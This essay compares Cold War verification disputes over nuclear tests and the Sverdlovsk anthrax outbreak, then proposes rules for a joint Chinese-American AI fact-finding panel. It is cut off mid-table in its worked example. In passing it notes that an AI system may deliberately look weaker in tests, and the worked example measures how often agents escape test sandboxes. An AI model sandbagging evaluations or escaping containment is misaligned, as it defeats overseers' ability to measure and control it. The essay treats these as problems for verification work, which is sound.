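Underground tests were the hardest to police, because a small explosion looks much like a small earthquake on a seismograph. The experts estimated that each year 20 to 100 earthquakes on the continents would be indistinguishable from a 5-kiloton explosion (one kiloton is the energy of 1,000 tons of TNT). Inspectors would visit the suspicious events, which Air & Space Forces Magazine's *What are the Prospects for a Nuclear Test Ban?* put at two to eight a month. The experts had seismic measurements from only one underground explosion, a 1.7-kiloton American test in Nevada called Rainier. They nevertheless agreed that a "workable and effective" control system was feasible, and diplomats began negotiating a treaty on 31 October.

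### New data and a hole in the ground

That same month the United States finished the Hardtack II test series. Five of its underground explosions produced strong seismic waves, and the data from them suggested that small tests would be considerably harder to detect and identify than the experts had thought. According to the US State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation Among Principals of Geneva Test Group*, Fisk told officials that the new data were much more reliable than Rainier's. American negotiators presented the data in Geneva in January 1959. The Soviets refused to study them for most of that year, and The Harvard Crimson (1959) reported that the Soviets called the data an attempt to sabotage the conference.

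A calculation also threatened the agreement. Edward Teller, a physicist who wanted testing to continue, suggested that scientists at RAND work out what would happen if a country exploded a bomb inside a large underground cavity. They concluded that the cavity could make the seismic waves up to 300 times weaker, so a bomb 20 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima might escape detection.

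Scientists from the two countries, with a small British team, met again in November and December 1959. Yevgeny Fedorov, the geophysicist who led the Soviet side, treated the 1958 report as binding. His colleagues objected that the Americans had recorded Hardtack II on a seismograph that did not meet the report's specifications. Fisk replied that no existing instrument met them, including the Soviet ones.

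The two sides also drew different lines through the data. If Y is an explosion's size, or yield, in kilotons and M is its seismic magnitude, the lines were

American: M = 3.65 + log Y

Soviet: M = 4.2 + ⅔ log Y

For a 20-kiloton explosion the lines nearly agree, giving magnitudes of 4.95 and 5.07. For a 1-kiloton explosion they give 3.65 and 4.2, and a cheat would have the best chance of hiding a small explosion. Earthquakes become roughly ten times as common with each one-point drop in magnitude, so putting a 1-kiloton test 0.55 lower means there are about 3.5 times as many earthquakes to tell apart from it. The Americans put the worldwide number at 25,000 a year and the Soviets at first put it at 7,400, a ratio of 3.4. The choice of line can therefore account for nearly all of that disagreement, but it does not explain why the Soviets later lowered their figure to 3,000.

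The choice of line depended partly on which readings the scientists kept. The Soviet seismologist Yurii Riznichenko left out two Californian stations that had given low readings, and every station between 1,100 and 2,500 kilometres from the explosions, where he thought magnitudes were unreliable. The Soviets also excluded data for the smaller explosions. The American statistician John Tukey accused Riznichenko of distorting the numbers. Scientists normally discard bad readings, and Riznichenko gave a seismological reason for his exclusions, but he looked for faults selectively, in data that threatened his side's case.

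### Why the Soviets suspected bad faith

The United States had insisted that scientists agree before diplomats negotiated, but once the scientists had agreed, it wanted to reopen the technical findings. The new data came from American tests and American instruments, and the cavity theory came from opponents of a ban. Albert Latter, a physicist who helped present the theory in 1959, had written a book with Teller that argued against a ban. Fedorov asked Fisk whether Latter had come to help end weapons testing or to keep it from ending.

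The Soviets had less reason to suspect Hans Bethe, who presented the theory alongside Latter. Bethe was an outspoken supporter of arms control, so he was arguing against his own political interest. He was also right that a cavity muffles an explosion. In 1966 the United States exploded a small nuclear device in a cavity in Mississippi salt, and the signal was about 70 times weaker than it would have been otherwise. That is well short of 300, but the Soviet scientists had argued that a cavity would make essentially no difference or might strengthen the signal.

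The American position had a weakness that neither side seems to have understood in 1959. The Hardtack II explosions were all in Nevada, where hot rock deep underground weakens seismic waves. *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993) explains that an explosion of the same size produces a larger signal at the main Soviet test sites. So even if the Americans were right about Nevada, they were probably too pessimistic about detecting tests in much of the Soviet Union. The worldwide earthquake totals also made the task look harder than it was. In March 1962, American and British experts predicted that the Geneva network would detect about 1,000 shallow events a year inside the Soviet Union, according to the US State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Delegation* (1962).

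Barth finds that in 1959 every scientist's technical position matched his nationality, even though the Americans disagreed about whether a test ban was desirable. He finds no evidence in the records that the Soviets doubted their own arguments, and no instruction to the Americans to disagree with them. Official transcripts are unlikely to include an admission of insincerity, so this does not prove that everyone was sincere, but it does suggest that two honest delegations could have disagreed in much the same way. The 1963 treaty banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground.

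### The doctors' account of Sverdlovsk

In April and May 1979, anthrax killed at least 66 people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg. The city had a military microbiology laboratory called Compound 19. If an anthrax weapon had escaped from it, the Soviet Union was violating the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972. When American diplomats asked for an explanation in March 1980, the Soviet government blamed meat from infected animals.

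Washington had its own reasons to prefer the other explanation. According to the National Security Archive, the Reagan administration made Sverdlovsk a major part of its case that Moscow was breaking the convention. That case also included allegations about "yellow rain", supposedly a toxin weapon used in Southeast Asia, which scientists later identified as bee droppings.

Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, helped the CIA assess the reports in 1980. One source, a doctor who had emigrated to Israel, thought the victims had inhaled anthrax spores. But in the Statecraft interview *How to Catch a Lab Leak*, Meselson recalls a strong argument for the meat theory. Textbooks said anthrax took five to seven days to develop, yet new cases had appeared for six weeks. A cloud of spores would have blown past once, but infected meat kept in refrigerators could have caused later cases. Meselson noticed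 that four villages with sick animals lay in a straight line, but thought a road might explain it.

Meselson had asked for years to visit Sverdlovsk. In August 1986 the Soviet government instead invited him to Moscow to meet four doctors who had worked in the city during the epidemic. His notes, *Discussions in Moscow Regarding Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak* (Meselson 1986), record their detailed account. They said that a plant outside the city had sold 29 tons of badly sterilized bone meal as animal feed. Animals caught anthrax, and their owners sold the meat privately. Of the 96 people who fell ill, 64 died. The doctors showed autopsy photographs and said that the inner surface of the lungs was undamaged in every case. In April 1988 two of them, with another Soviet colleague, told much the same story to more than 200 American scientists and officials.

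Some of the Americans found the Soviet account convincing. The Nobel-winning biologist Joshua Lederberg had written after his trip to Moscow in 1986 that it was "very likely to be true", according to the Northwest Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Soviet anthrax leak revisited as source of covid-19 sought*. Meselson (1988), in *The Biological Weapons Convention and the Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*, called the account plausible and asked for further study. He has since said that he was reporting what the Russians told him and had no firm belief of his own, but his 1988 article suggested that more Soviet documents might remove "any remaining reasonable doubt" that the outbreak was natural.

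The story was persuasive partly because much of it was true. Animals south of the city had died of anthrax, and officials had warned people about meat. Meselson brought home original leaflets from 1979, which proved that the warnings were genuine but not that meat was the cause. But his 1986 notes also record that no two patients came from the same household, which is odd if families had been eating infected meat together.

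It isn't clear which of the doctors knew that the story was false. Viktor Romanenko, a public health researcher in Sverdlovsk at the time, told a reporter decades later that he and his colleagues "all understood that this was utter nonsense". Meselson suspects that the lie began inside Compound 19, whose officers would have wanted to hide the accident from Moscow. If so, some of the visiting doctors may have believed it. Olga Yampolskaya, one of the four doctors Meselson met in 1986, later helped to disprove the story.

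### Graves, addresses and the wind

The collapse of the Soviet Union made a field study possible. In May 1992 a newspaper quoted Russia's new president, Boris Yeltsin, as saying that the KGB had admitted a military cause. He gave no details, and the head of his own committee on biological and chemical disarmament soon expressed doubt. Outsiders then had two contradictory official accounts and could choose between them only by trusting one of the speakers.

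A team of American and Russian researchers began work in the city that June and returned in August 1993. As Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues (1994) describe in *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*, the KGB had confiscated the hospital records, so the team started from a list of 68 dead that the Russian government had compiled from KGB files to compensate the families. The list matched the names on 61 gravestones and 41 of the 42 anthrax autopsies for which pathologists had kept notes. Jeanne Guillemin, a sociologist, directed interviews about 43 of the dead and 9 survivors, mainly to find out where each had worked.

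The researchers knew both the home and the workplace of 66 patients, and mapped where each had probably been during the day in the first week of April. Most of these places were in a strip about 4 kilometres long that ran from Compound 19 to the southern edge of the city. Of the 66 patients, 60 worked, lived or attended military classes in the strip. Three of the other six had jobs, such as driving a truck, that could have taken them there.

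Five reservists helped to fix the date because they lived and worked elsewhere but had attended daytime classes at an army base next to Compound 19, beginning on Monday 2 April. The first known patients fell ill on 4 April. Records from the city's airport showed that between those dates the wind had blown along the strip only on 2 April, for most of the day. Fewer than 2 percent of the reports from the rest of the month gave a wind from that direction. Animals had died of anthrax in six villages along the same line, as far as 50 kilometres away, a pattern that infected meat would not explain. Some of the livestock records came from Pyotr Burgasov, the former deputy health minister who had helped to present the meat story in 1988.

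The researchers also answered the argument that had impressed Meselson in 1980. The short incubation time he had relied on came from very few human cases. Experiments on monkeys showed that spores can survive in the lungs for weeks, and that the disease can take up to about 90 days to appear. The longest delay among the dead in Sverdlovsk was 43 days. Russian pathologists had meanwhile published autopsy evidence that the victims had inhaled the spores. *New Evidence on the 1979 Soviet Anthrax Epidemic* (Meselson, 1993) described their findings for other specialists.

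The map and the weather records established where the spores came from, but not what Compound 19 had been doing with them. The researchers' estimates of the amount released ranged from a few milligrams to nearly a gram. A retired counterintelligence officer said in 1992 that a technician had forgotten to replace a filter, but his account, too, is testimony rather than physical evidence. Some suspicious Western analysts wrongly speculated that Soviet scientists had engineered a deadlier strain. Scientific American's *Time to Worry about Anthrax Again* says this took 37 years to disprove.

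### Had Soviet tests broken the limit?

In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to keep underground nuclear tests below 150 kilotons. American analysts estimated the size of Soviet tests from seismic waves that reached stations abroad, using a formula based mainly on explosions in Nevada. Since Nevada's rock weakens the waves, the formula made tests elsewhere look too large. For an 80-kiloton American test in Alaska in 1965, the formula gave 300 kilotons.

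After both countries began observing the limit in 1976, American estimates put some Soviet tests well above it. In 1977 the Air Force's scientific reviewers agreed that the formula needed correcting for the Soviet site, but to avoid missing a violation, they chose a correction only about half as large as the data suggested. Because magnitude is a logarithmic scale, half a correction leaves a large error. If the formula made every Soviet test look three times too big, for example, the full correction would divide the estimate by 3, but half of it would divide by only √3, or about 1.7. A legal test of 150 kilotons would still look like 260.

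From 1981 to 1990 the US government repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations. Van der Vink and Paine blame the inadequate correction and accuse officials who opposed a complete test ban of exaggerating the uncertainty. Seismologists considered the estimates accurate to within a factor of two, meaning 95 percent of measurements of a 150-kiloton test would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. Defence officials told Congress that a test measured at 150 might therefore be 300. But a 300-kiloton explosion had only about a 1 in 40 chance of measuring 150 or less, so a government that wanted to cheat could not count on it.

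Several independent measurements would reduce the uncertainty. If each of n methods is accurate to within a factor of two, together they are accurate to within

2^(1/√n)

That is about 1.6 for two methods and 1.5 for three. Some of the additional methods worked best with stations inside the Soviet Union, which American planners in the 1970s did not expect to get.

### Stations near Semipalatinsk

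On 28 May 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to put three seismic stations around each country's main nuclear test site. American scientists installed the first instruments near the Soviet site, close to Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, that July (Los Angeles Times, *The World*, 1986). The Natural Resources Defense Council's *Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project Status Report* (1986) states that the purpose was to show that verification was no obstacle to a test ban. Paine worked for the group, so his account of the dispute is not neutral either, but the group's aims could not affect what the seismometers recorded.

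The US government was less accommodating than the Soviet one. It would let Soviet seismologists visit the planned station sites around the Nevada test site only if they also watched a nuclear test and a demonstration of CORRTEX, the method it preferred for measuring yields. In 1987 the White House rejected a congressional proposal for 12 official stations in the Soviet Union, while complaining that seismologists had no hard data from there.

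The Soviet Union suspended its nuclear tests from August 1985 to February 1987, so at first the stations had none to record. They could still help calibrate the site. The *Executive Summary* of a 1988 study by the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, explains that the Soviets set off chemical explosions of known size near the test site. A seismograph 255 kilometres away clearly recorded one equivalent to 10 tons of TNT. A seismologist who knows both the size of an explosion and the strength of its signal can calculate how well the local rock carries seismic waves, instead of borrowing a figure from Nevada. But that explosion was 15,000 times smaller than the treaty limit, so it couldn't by itself show how large the biggest Soviet tests had been.

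### Two explosions in 1988

The two governments then arranged to measure full-sized nuclear tests together. Specialists from their weapons laboratories designed the Joint Verification Experiment, with one explosion in Nevada and one at Semipalatinsk. According to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment*, both sides took measurements on site. One method, CORRTEX, used a cable in a hole about ten metres from the bomb. The shock wave crushed the cable as it spread, and the wave's speed indicated the yield.

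CORRTEX measured the Nevada test, on 17 August, at 155 to 163 kilotons, above the legal limit. The Soviet news agency TASS reported that Soviet seismic stations had measured it at 140, the planned yield. American officials said that the test had complied with the treaty, and they were probably right, since CORRTEX had a margin of error of about 30 percent. These officials had been much slower to allow for measurement error when they judged Soviet tests.

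On 14 September the two sides measured an explosion at Semipalatinsk. In *Comparison of Seismic and Hydrodynamic Yield Determinations*, Sykes and Ekstrom estimated the explosion's yield from seismic waves at 113 kilotons, very close to the on-site measurements. They gave the uncertainty as a factor of 1.28 at the 68 percent level, or a range of about 88 to 145 kilotons.

This one measurement improved the estimates for earlier tests too, because seismic stations abroad had already recorded them. If two explosions at the same site differ in magnitude by d, then

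yield of the old test = 113 × 10^(d ÷ s)

where s is how much the magnitude rises when the yield goes up tenfold. With an s of 0.8, for example, an old test that read 0.1 higher than the joint one had a yield of about 150 kilotons. The rock varied within the site, which left some error. NORSAR (1989), a Norwegian seismic institute, found a consistent difference between readings from its north-eastern and south-western parts.

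Soviet scientists also published the yields of many past tests. Van der Vink and Paine compared four of these yields with Norwegian recordings and found that the two agreed to within 30 percent. This is weaker evidence of honesty than it seems, because if the Soviets had understated all four yields by the same proportion, the figures would have fitted the recordings just as well, with a different formula relating yields to recordings. The joint test removed much of this doubt, because Americans had measured its yield themselves.

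Sykes and Ekstrom concluded that their result supported earlier findings that the Soviets had complied with the treaty. The Office of Technology Assessment had already found that past Soviet tests were consistent with the 150-kiloton limit. A few estimates were above the limit, but within the normal scatter. The estimates cannot rule out a test slightly over the limit, but they give little support to the charge of repeated violations. In 1990 the Bush administration dropped the phrase "likely violation" and said only that "past evidence suggested" some tests had been too large. The Senate approved the treaty unanimously that September. Warmer relations with Moscow surely helped, and it is hard to say how much of the change was due to the measurements.

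The US government still preferred CORRTEX. The White House said in a statement that the experiments had shown the method was effective (Reagan Library, 1988). But the cable had to be in place before the explosion, so the method could not detect a secret test. A former Pentagon official wrote in 1988 that some in the government valued it because discussing it would delay a complete ban. The government also refused to release the yields Moscow had supplied for five older tests, although, according to van der Vink and Paine, Moscow had agreed to publication.

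### Testimony and measurement

| Case | What rested on someone's word | What rested on instruments or records | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva, 1958–59 | Little, though each side questioned the other's motives | Seismic records of a few American tests | Shared data |
| Sverdlovsk, 1986–88 | The cause of the deaths and the state of the lungs | Leaflets and photographs that Soviet doctors supplied | Meetings in Moscow and the United States |
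| Sverdlovsk, 1992–94 | Where many of the victims had been | Graves, autopsy notes, livestock and weather records | The city and its residents |
| Semipalatinsk, 1986–88 | The yields of most past tests | Seismic and cable measurements | The test site and the land around it |

In 1959 Soviet and American scientists had the same seismic records but still disagreed, because they had not settled beforehand which readings to count or how to convert them. In 1988 they had agreed on the experiment in advance, and each side measured the explosions for itself.

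Testimony was useful too. The 1994 study relied on relatives' memories of where the victims had worked. But dozens of families answered a simple question, and they could hardly have known what pattern their answers would make on a map. In 1988, by contrast, the Americans had relied on a few officials to tell them the conclusion. The 1994 researchers also did no interviews inside Compound 19 and got their wind data from an American archive, so they could show where the spores came from without learning the laboratory's secrets.

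None of this applies easily to AI. The Geneva scientists argued about how well a monitoring network would work, and neither side had to describe its own secret weapons. Chinese and American experts might argue in the same way about whether a benchmark is reliable, but we can't infer from Geneva how frankly they would discuss unreleased models.

Researchers got into Sverdlovsk only after the Soviet state had collapsed, but the evidence of the accident (graves, tissue samples and grieving families) was still there 13 years later. An unreleased AI model may leave few traces outside the laboratory that built it, and its owners can delete it. A false claim about AI could shape export controls or a treaty, and be long out of date, before anyone had a similar chance to check it.

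At Semipalatinsk, the Soviets would have gained little by choosing an unusually small bomb for the joint test. The test was meant to show how an explosion's size related to its signal, and foreign stations had already recorded the signals from larger tests. But a country that lets foreigners examine a weak AI model reveals nothing about a stronger one it has kept back, because foreigners have no recorded signals from hidden models to use for comparison. AI capability also has no agreed unit like the kiloton.

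## How to design a joint inquiry that does not rest on anyone's word

Chinese and American scientists who want to establish facts about AI together have no agreed unit of measurement, so they must first decide what to measure. They also have to consider the consequences of an answer, because a correct answer to some questions could put both countries in more danger.

### What rivals do when they learn where they stand

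*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models two states racing to build a powerful and dangerous technology. Each has a research capability, x, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Safety slows a state down, so its performance in the race is x − s. The winner then uses the technology, and the winner's s is the chance that this goes well. Winning safely is worth 1 to a state, and a disaster is worth 0 to both. A rival's safe victory is worth 1 − η, where η (eta) measures how much the state minds losing.

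A state's chance of winning depends on its lead in performance, d, and on how decisive the race is, m:

chance of winning = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−m × d))

If m is 1, a lead of 0.1 wins about 52 percent of the time, so luck decides most races. If m is 20, the same lead wins 88 percent of the time.

In the extreme case, the state with the better performance always wins. If each state knows only its own capability, the winner's safety is x ÷ (1 + η). If both states know both capabilities, the leader's safety is the gap in capability divided by η, up to 1. The table uses an η of 0.9.

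| Capabilities | Chance of disaster if each knows only its own | Chance of disaster if both know both |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 and 0.4 | 26% | 0% |
| 1.0 and 0.9 | 47% | 89% |

A state can be careful if it learns it is far ahead of its rival, but if it learns the rival is just behind, it has to give up nearly all its safety precautions to stay in front.

When luck matters more, a state gains less by cutting corners, and openness becomes safer on average. In the numerical example that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, shared knowledge reduces the risk when m is below 6 and increases it when m is above 6. At an m of 6, a state with a lead of 0.1 wins about 65 percent of the time.

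Their historical evidence is weaker than their mathematics. Sputnik showed two close rivals how their capabilities compared and set off a space race, while South Africa built nuclear weapons in secret and no rival raced to match it. They also suggest that the Soviet Union might have prevented the missile race by credibly revealing how few missiles it had. That is doubtful, since the United States kept building missiles after its satellites had revealed the same thing. The history illustrates the model but hardly tests it, because there is only one case for each combination of gap and secrecy.

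A wide gap in capabilities may not calm rivals either. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, argue that if other governments came to see American AI as a threat to their survival, they might take extreme action to stop it, even if the feared capability was technically impossible. The model of Emery-Xu and colleagues leaves out this danger because a state that has fallen behind can only race or give up.

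### When to leave the ranking alone

Released American and Chinese AI systems are close in capability. People who expect AI systems to build their own successors soon also tend to think that a small lead could be decisive. In the race model, openness is most dangerous when rivals are close and the race is decisive. A panel adds little danger by repeating a public ranking of released systems, but it could add a good deal by ranking unreleased systems or secret programmes.

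Before it knows the result, the panel has to decide whether to rank the two countries' AI capabilities. A sensible test is whether its members would be willing to publish whatever they found. If a finding that the countries are level would lead them to race, the panel should study something else. Ranking makes more sense when a false belief in a wide gap is already driving policy, as it did with missiles in 1960, and when the panel can get good evidence.

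Several experts have suggested starting with risks that both countries face. China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) reports on a discussion in Washington in October. There, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment proposed technical exchanges on how to evaluate the risk of losing control of a model and how to build test environments, or sandboxes, that really contain one. He thought these exchanges could improve safety without binding limits on either side. Kyle Chan of Brookings suggested beginning with incidents that are already public. James Lewis, who has negotiated with China, said arms control was the wrong framework for now, partly because negotiators lack the data.

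A danger that rival states share can still be a bad topic for joint inquiry. In *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) ask whether joint work in each area would advance dangerous capabilities, help the rival in particular, expose secrets, or give someone a chance to do harm, for instance by hiding a flaw in shared software. Tests of whether a model could help make a nuclear or biological weapon are poor candidates because the testers need to know secrets about weapons. Verification methods and shared protocols are the best candidates. In a precedent from the early 1960s, the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for locks that prevent unauthorized nuclear detonations. The locks were simple enough to explain without revealing anything important about the weapons.

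Verification methods are also a good topic for joint inquiry because close rivals, who may have the most to fear from a ranking, would also need the most checking if they ever agreed to stop. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) models a pause in AI development between a leader and a follower six months behind. Under his assumptions, the follower would need 12 months to catch a leader that had stopped. If the follower had as much compute as the leader, it would need only 4.4 months, and deterring it from cheating would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. The inputs come from a scenario rather than from measurements of either country, but the direction of the result is plausible.

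### Ranking evidence by how much trust it needs

Once a panel has a question, it can sort the available evidence by what a suspicious member would still have to take on trust.

| Evidence | Example | What the listener must still trust |
|---|---|---|
| An object both sides can test | A model whose weights anyone can download | Almost nothing |
| A measurement made together | A closed model answering questions that visitors chose | That it is the model its owners say it is, and is doing its best |
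| Records open to checking | Chip invoices, electricity bills, logs of training runs | That the records are genuine and complete |
| Bare testimony | "We have no stronger model" | Everything |

Two laboratories that download the same model can check that their copies match by comparing fingerprints, which are short codes computed from a file. If anyone alters the file, its fingerprint changes. The laboratories can then run the same tests in different countries without meeting. The joint nuclear explosions of 1988 provided shared measurements, the gravestones of Sverdlovsk provided records, and the Soviet doctors provided testimony.

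The order is only a starting point. An honest answer is better evidence than a forged invoice, and separate answers from many people, like those of the Sverdlovsk families, are better evidence than one official's. Records are also more reliable when two parties with different interests hold copies. For example, a Chinese company's list of the chips it has bought is stronger evidence if it matches the seller's list.

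A system's owners, or the system itself, can make it look weaker in tests than it is, so a finding that it lacks a capability is much less secure than a finding that it has one. If a model solves a problem that rival scientists chose, under conditions they control, it can solve that problem. If it fails, the panel can report only that it did not find the ability in this version, with these methods, by this date.

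Even with a system that is doing its best, failure leaves some doubt. If a model fails in all of n independent attempts, its true success rate could still, at 95 percent confidence, be as high as about

3 ÷ n

If a system fails all 60 attempts at a task, its true success rate could still be as high as about 5 percent, at 95 percent confidence. After 300 failures, that limit falls to about 1 percent. More attempts reduce the uncertainty due to chance, but they don't show whether the system was performing as well as it could. The best remedy is to let the people who most want to find the ability search for it, with full access and plenty of time. This is practical for a model with public weights but much harder for a closed one, because its owners would have to give a rival the same freedom.

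### Proposals for checking AI claims between states

Under the treaty on intermediate-range missiles, arms inspectors could tell one type of missile from another by measuring the neutrons each gave off. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) gives this example and points out that trained experts on both sides could check such a reading against an objective standard. AI has no comparable method for detecting a harmful outcome in advance.

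Researchers have proposed several partial substitutes for trusting anyone's word. *AI Integrity* (2026) recommends that developers keep cryptographically signed records of each version of a model, including its training data sources and test results. A signature makes it hard to change a record later without detection, but it can't show that the record was true or complete when it was signed. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) aims to solve part of that problem by fingerprinting everything that enters or leaves a cluster of AI chips, so that the owner cannot tamper with the evidence and the two sides need not agree on a processor they both trust. Deciding whether the declared work complies with an agreement is a separate task.

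Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, describe chips with a built-in device that could prove what the chips had been used for. Two blocs that distrust each other could each supply a security processor for the device. Everything would pass through both processors, and the device would lock if their outputs differed. Each bloc could also build one of two nested protective casings. Neither bloc would have to trust the other's parts, though both would have to trust the mechanism that compares the outputs.

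They also suggest taking one finished device in every 1,000 for detailed examination. If a factory had produced n compromised devices, the chance of catching at least one would be

1 − 0.999ⁿ

The sample has a 63 percent chance of including at least one compromised device if there are 1,000 of them, but only a 0.1 percent chance if there is one. Sampling therefore works against large-scale cheating. It would do little to stop someone from copying a powerful model out of the system, which Aarne and Petrie say may take only one compromised device.

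Large data centres are easier to find than small ones. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) concludes that outsiders can detect a data centre with the computing power of about 10,000 H100 chips, although this figure rests on a single analysis. The paper does not cover how the United States and China would each check that the other was enforcing an agreement at home. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) adds that published research on verification can also help people who want to evade it.

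None of these systems is ready to settle a dispute between the two governments, so a panel that meets in the next year or two will have to rely mainly on released models, ordinary records and careful procedure.

### What joint fact-finding has achieved

Joint fact-finding has developed mostly in local environmental disputes. Much of the work comes from Lawrence Susskind, a planning scholar at MIT, who was writing with Connie Ozawa about mediating disputes over science as early as 1985. *A Dialogue, Not a Diatribe* (Karl, Susskind and Wallace, 2007) sets three minimum conditions for the procedure. All the main parties must help frame the inquiry, they must choose a professional neutral to manage it, and the decision-making body must promise to accept a written report and answer for how it uses the findings.

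Two of the three cases went smoothly. In 1996, environmental groups threatened to sue over a flood-control project in San Jose, California. The parties agreed on criteria for judging the alternatives, and a technical subcommittee of experts they had nominated compared the options within seven months. They ratified a plan in 1998. Later that year, five scientists met for two and a half days to discuss farm water use around San Francisco Bay, after earlier attempts had collapsed. Their recommendation to use incentives in place of standard practices helped shape a programme that a wide range of groups accepted.

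The third case, in Maine, is more like a quarrel between states. In the early 1990s some residents of four towns blamed a paper mill for what they believed was an unusual number of cancers. The mill employed about 35 percent of the local workforce. Residents and government agencies formed a coalition in 1994 and hired an epidemiologist. They disagreed about whether to study what caused cancer or how common it was, and settled on the latter. The coalition could not agree on what the results meant, and neither could the outside reviewers it consulted. Nine of the ten members of the technical subcommittee endorsed its report, and the tenth wrote a letter explaining his objections.

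The coalition never established whether there was a cancer cluster or whether the mill was responsible. Karl and colleagues still count the case as a success because it led to cancer screening and other health programmes and helped residents work together. The towns did benefit, but a government deciding on export controls would want the factual question settled.

This record is encouraging but limited. Karl and colleagues chose their cases because they were successes, and the Consensus Building Institute, which Susskind founded, managed the one in Maine. Schenk, Vogel and colleagues (2016), in *Joint Fact-Finding in Practice*, found some value in an inquiry into climate risks to infrastructure in Rotterdam, but one of them had taken part in it, and they note that there were relatively few examples to study. In California, a threatened lawsuit or a deadline pushed the parties towards a result.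 A Chinese–American panel would have no court to push it towards a result and no shared government to act on its report, so both governments would have to promise beforehand to respond in writing.

### Rules for the panel

Members should agree on the question, the method and the threshold for each conclusion before they see any results. Otherwise they will argue about which measurements count once they know whom the measurements help, as the scientists in Geneva did in 1959. The Maine coalition had chosen a question but apparently had no agreed rule for turning the epidemiologist's numbers into an answer. Members should also specify in advance which results would leave the question open.

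Next, each member should privately write down an estimate for both countries and give it to an outside member in a sealed envelope. This makes it harder for people to follow the head of their delegation, or to claim later that they had expected the result. Asking about both countries also lets the panel see whether Chinese or American members rate their own country's systems higher than everyone else does. The estimates should cover only things the panel is about to measure, because giving an estimate of a secret programme could itself be a crime. A government could still dictate its delegates' numbers, although five identical estimates from five scientists would look suspicious.

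Experimenters can try to reduce bias by letting students read a case file before assigning them to a side, but scientists on a joint panel already have a nationality. The panel can get part of any benefit by labeling the AI systems A and B and revealing their names only after members have written their conclusions, though this fails if a model's style identifies it. The evidence that late assignment helps is shaky, so it would be wrong to rely on this method. Asking each delegation to list the weaknesses in its own case has somewhat better support and takes an afternoon.

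Mixed teams should make the measurements. Scientists from one country might, without meaning to cheat, recheck only the results they disliked, and a colleague from the other country would probably notice. Outside members can hold the envelopes and settle disputes about procedure. They should have a range of views, which Team B lacked. Being paid need not compromise them, as in San Jose, where the project's sponsors paid the facilitators but a contract made the facilitators answerable to the whole group.

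A known partisan can sometimes persuade their own side to accept what it would refuse from a neutral outsider. In Maine, a member trained in epidemiology, who represented people wanting to study causes, helped secure agreement on the narrower question.

The panel should label every factual statement in its report as something it was shown or something it was told. For example, it might be shown that a model ran on 64 chips but only told that the laboratory has no others. Without labels, people tend to treat testimony as fact as they repeat it, which happened when American scientists passed on the Soviet explanation of the Sverdlovsk deaths.

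Dissenters should be able to publish their reasons beside the main finding. This guards against false unanimity and keeps one person from stopping a report by refusing to sign. During the discussions, a list of open disagreements can help. The Maine group used one to set contentious subjects aside and keep working.

New data wrecked the Geneva agreement, so the panel should say in advance what kind of evidence would reopen a finding and who would check it. Findings about AI also need an expiry date. In Gan's example, the follower's catch-up time falls from 12 months to less than 6 over a two-year pause, simply because the follower has more compute.

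Finally, scientists need protection from reprisal, or they will avoid reporting anything their governments dislike. Each government could give its delegates written permission to discuss specified subjects, and the panel could keep individual votes and estimates secret. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, combines protection for whistleblowers with criminal penalties for staff who leak. These provisions could easily conflict, so a panel would have to define which disclosures it protects. The panel could not enforce that protection inside either country, so scientists would still have to rely on their own government's word that it won't punish them.

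### Scoring forecasts

A panel could also score its members' sealed forecasts. The usual measure is the Brier penalty, the squared difference between the probability someone states and what happens, counting 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose a scientist believes there is a 70 percent chance that a model will pass a test. If they state a probability of q, their expected penalty is

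0.7 × (1 − q)² + 0.3 × q² = 0.21 + (q − 0.7)²

Someone who believes the probability is 70 percent faces an expected penalty of 0.21 for saying 70 percent and about 0.27 for saying 95 percent. Any answer other than 70 percent raises the expected penalty, so the score rewards people for stating what they believe.

The reward for honest forecasting is small and slow. On a single question, the exaggerator gets the better score seven times in ten because the event usually happens. The honest forecaster's expected advantage would reach twice its standard error only after more than 50 independent questions like this one. A panel that resolves five questions a year would need more than a decade, and most of its members would have left by then.

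A score difference of 0.06 also won't deter exaggeration by a government that hopes to avoid export controls. It can promote the delegate who exaggerated, or send someone else next year. Modest incentives do little to correct sincere bias, as the bonuses in the motorcycle experiment showed. Scores mainly help members who want to know whether their own judgments are biased, and they work only for events that everyone can eventually see.

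### One question from draft to report

To see how the rules fit together, suppose twelve scientists, four from China, four from the United States and four from other countries, want to study AI agents that escape test environments. One proposes asking which country's agents escape more often. The panel rejects the question because an answer about unreleased models would rank the countries, and nobody could check it.

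The panel instead chooses to ask how often an agent built on an openly released model escapes from a widely used test environment, and whether a proposed repair reduces escapes by at least half. An escape means reaching a marked file on a harmless computer that the panel owns. The panel will say that the repair meets its standard only if the whole 95 percent range for the reduction is above one half.

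The members choose one released model from each country. Two mixed teams, one in each country, confirm that their files have the same fingerprints. Before the tests, the members submit sealed estimates of how often each model will escape. The Chinese members' estimates average 6 percent for the Chinese model and 12 percent for the American one, while the American members' estimates average 12 percent for the Chinese model and 6 percent for the American one. The teams then run each model the same number of times, labeled A and B.

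| | Runs | Escapes | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the repair | 400 | 40 | 10% |
| With the repair | 400 | 12 | 3% |

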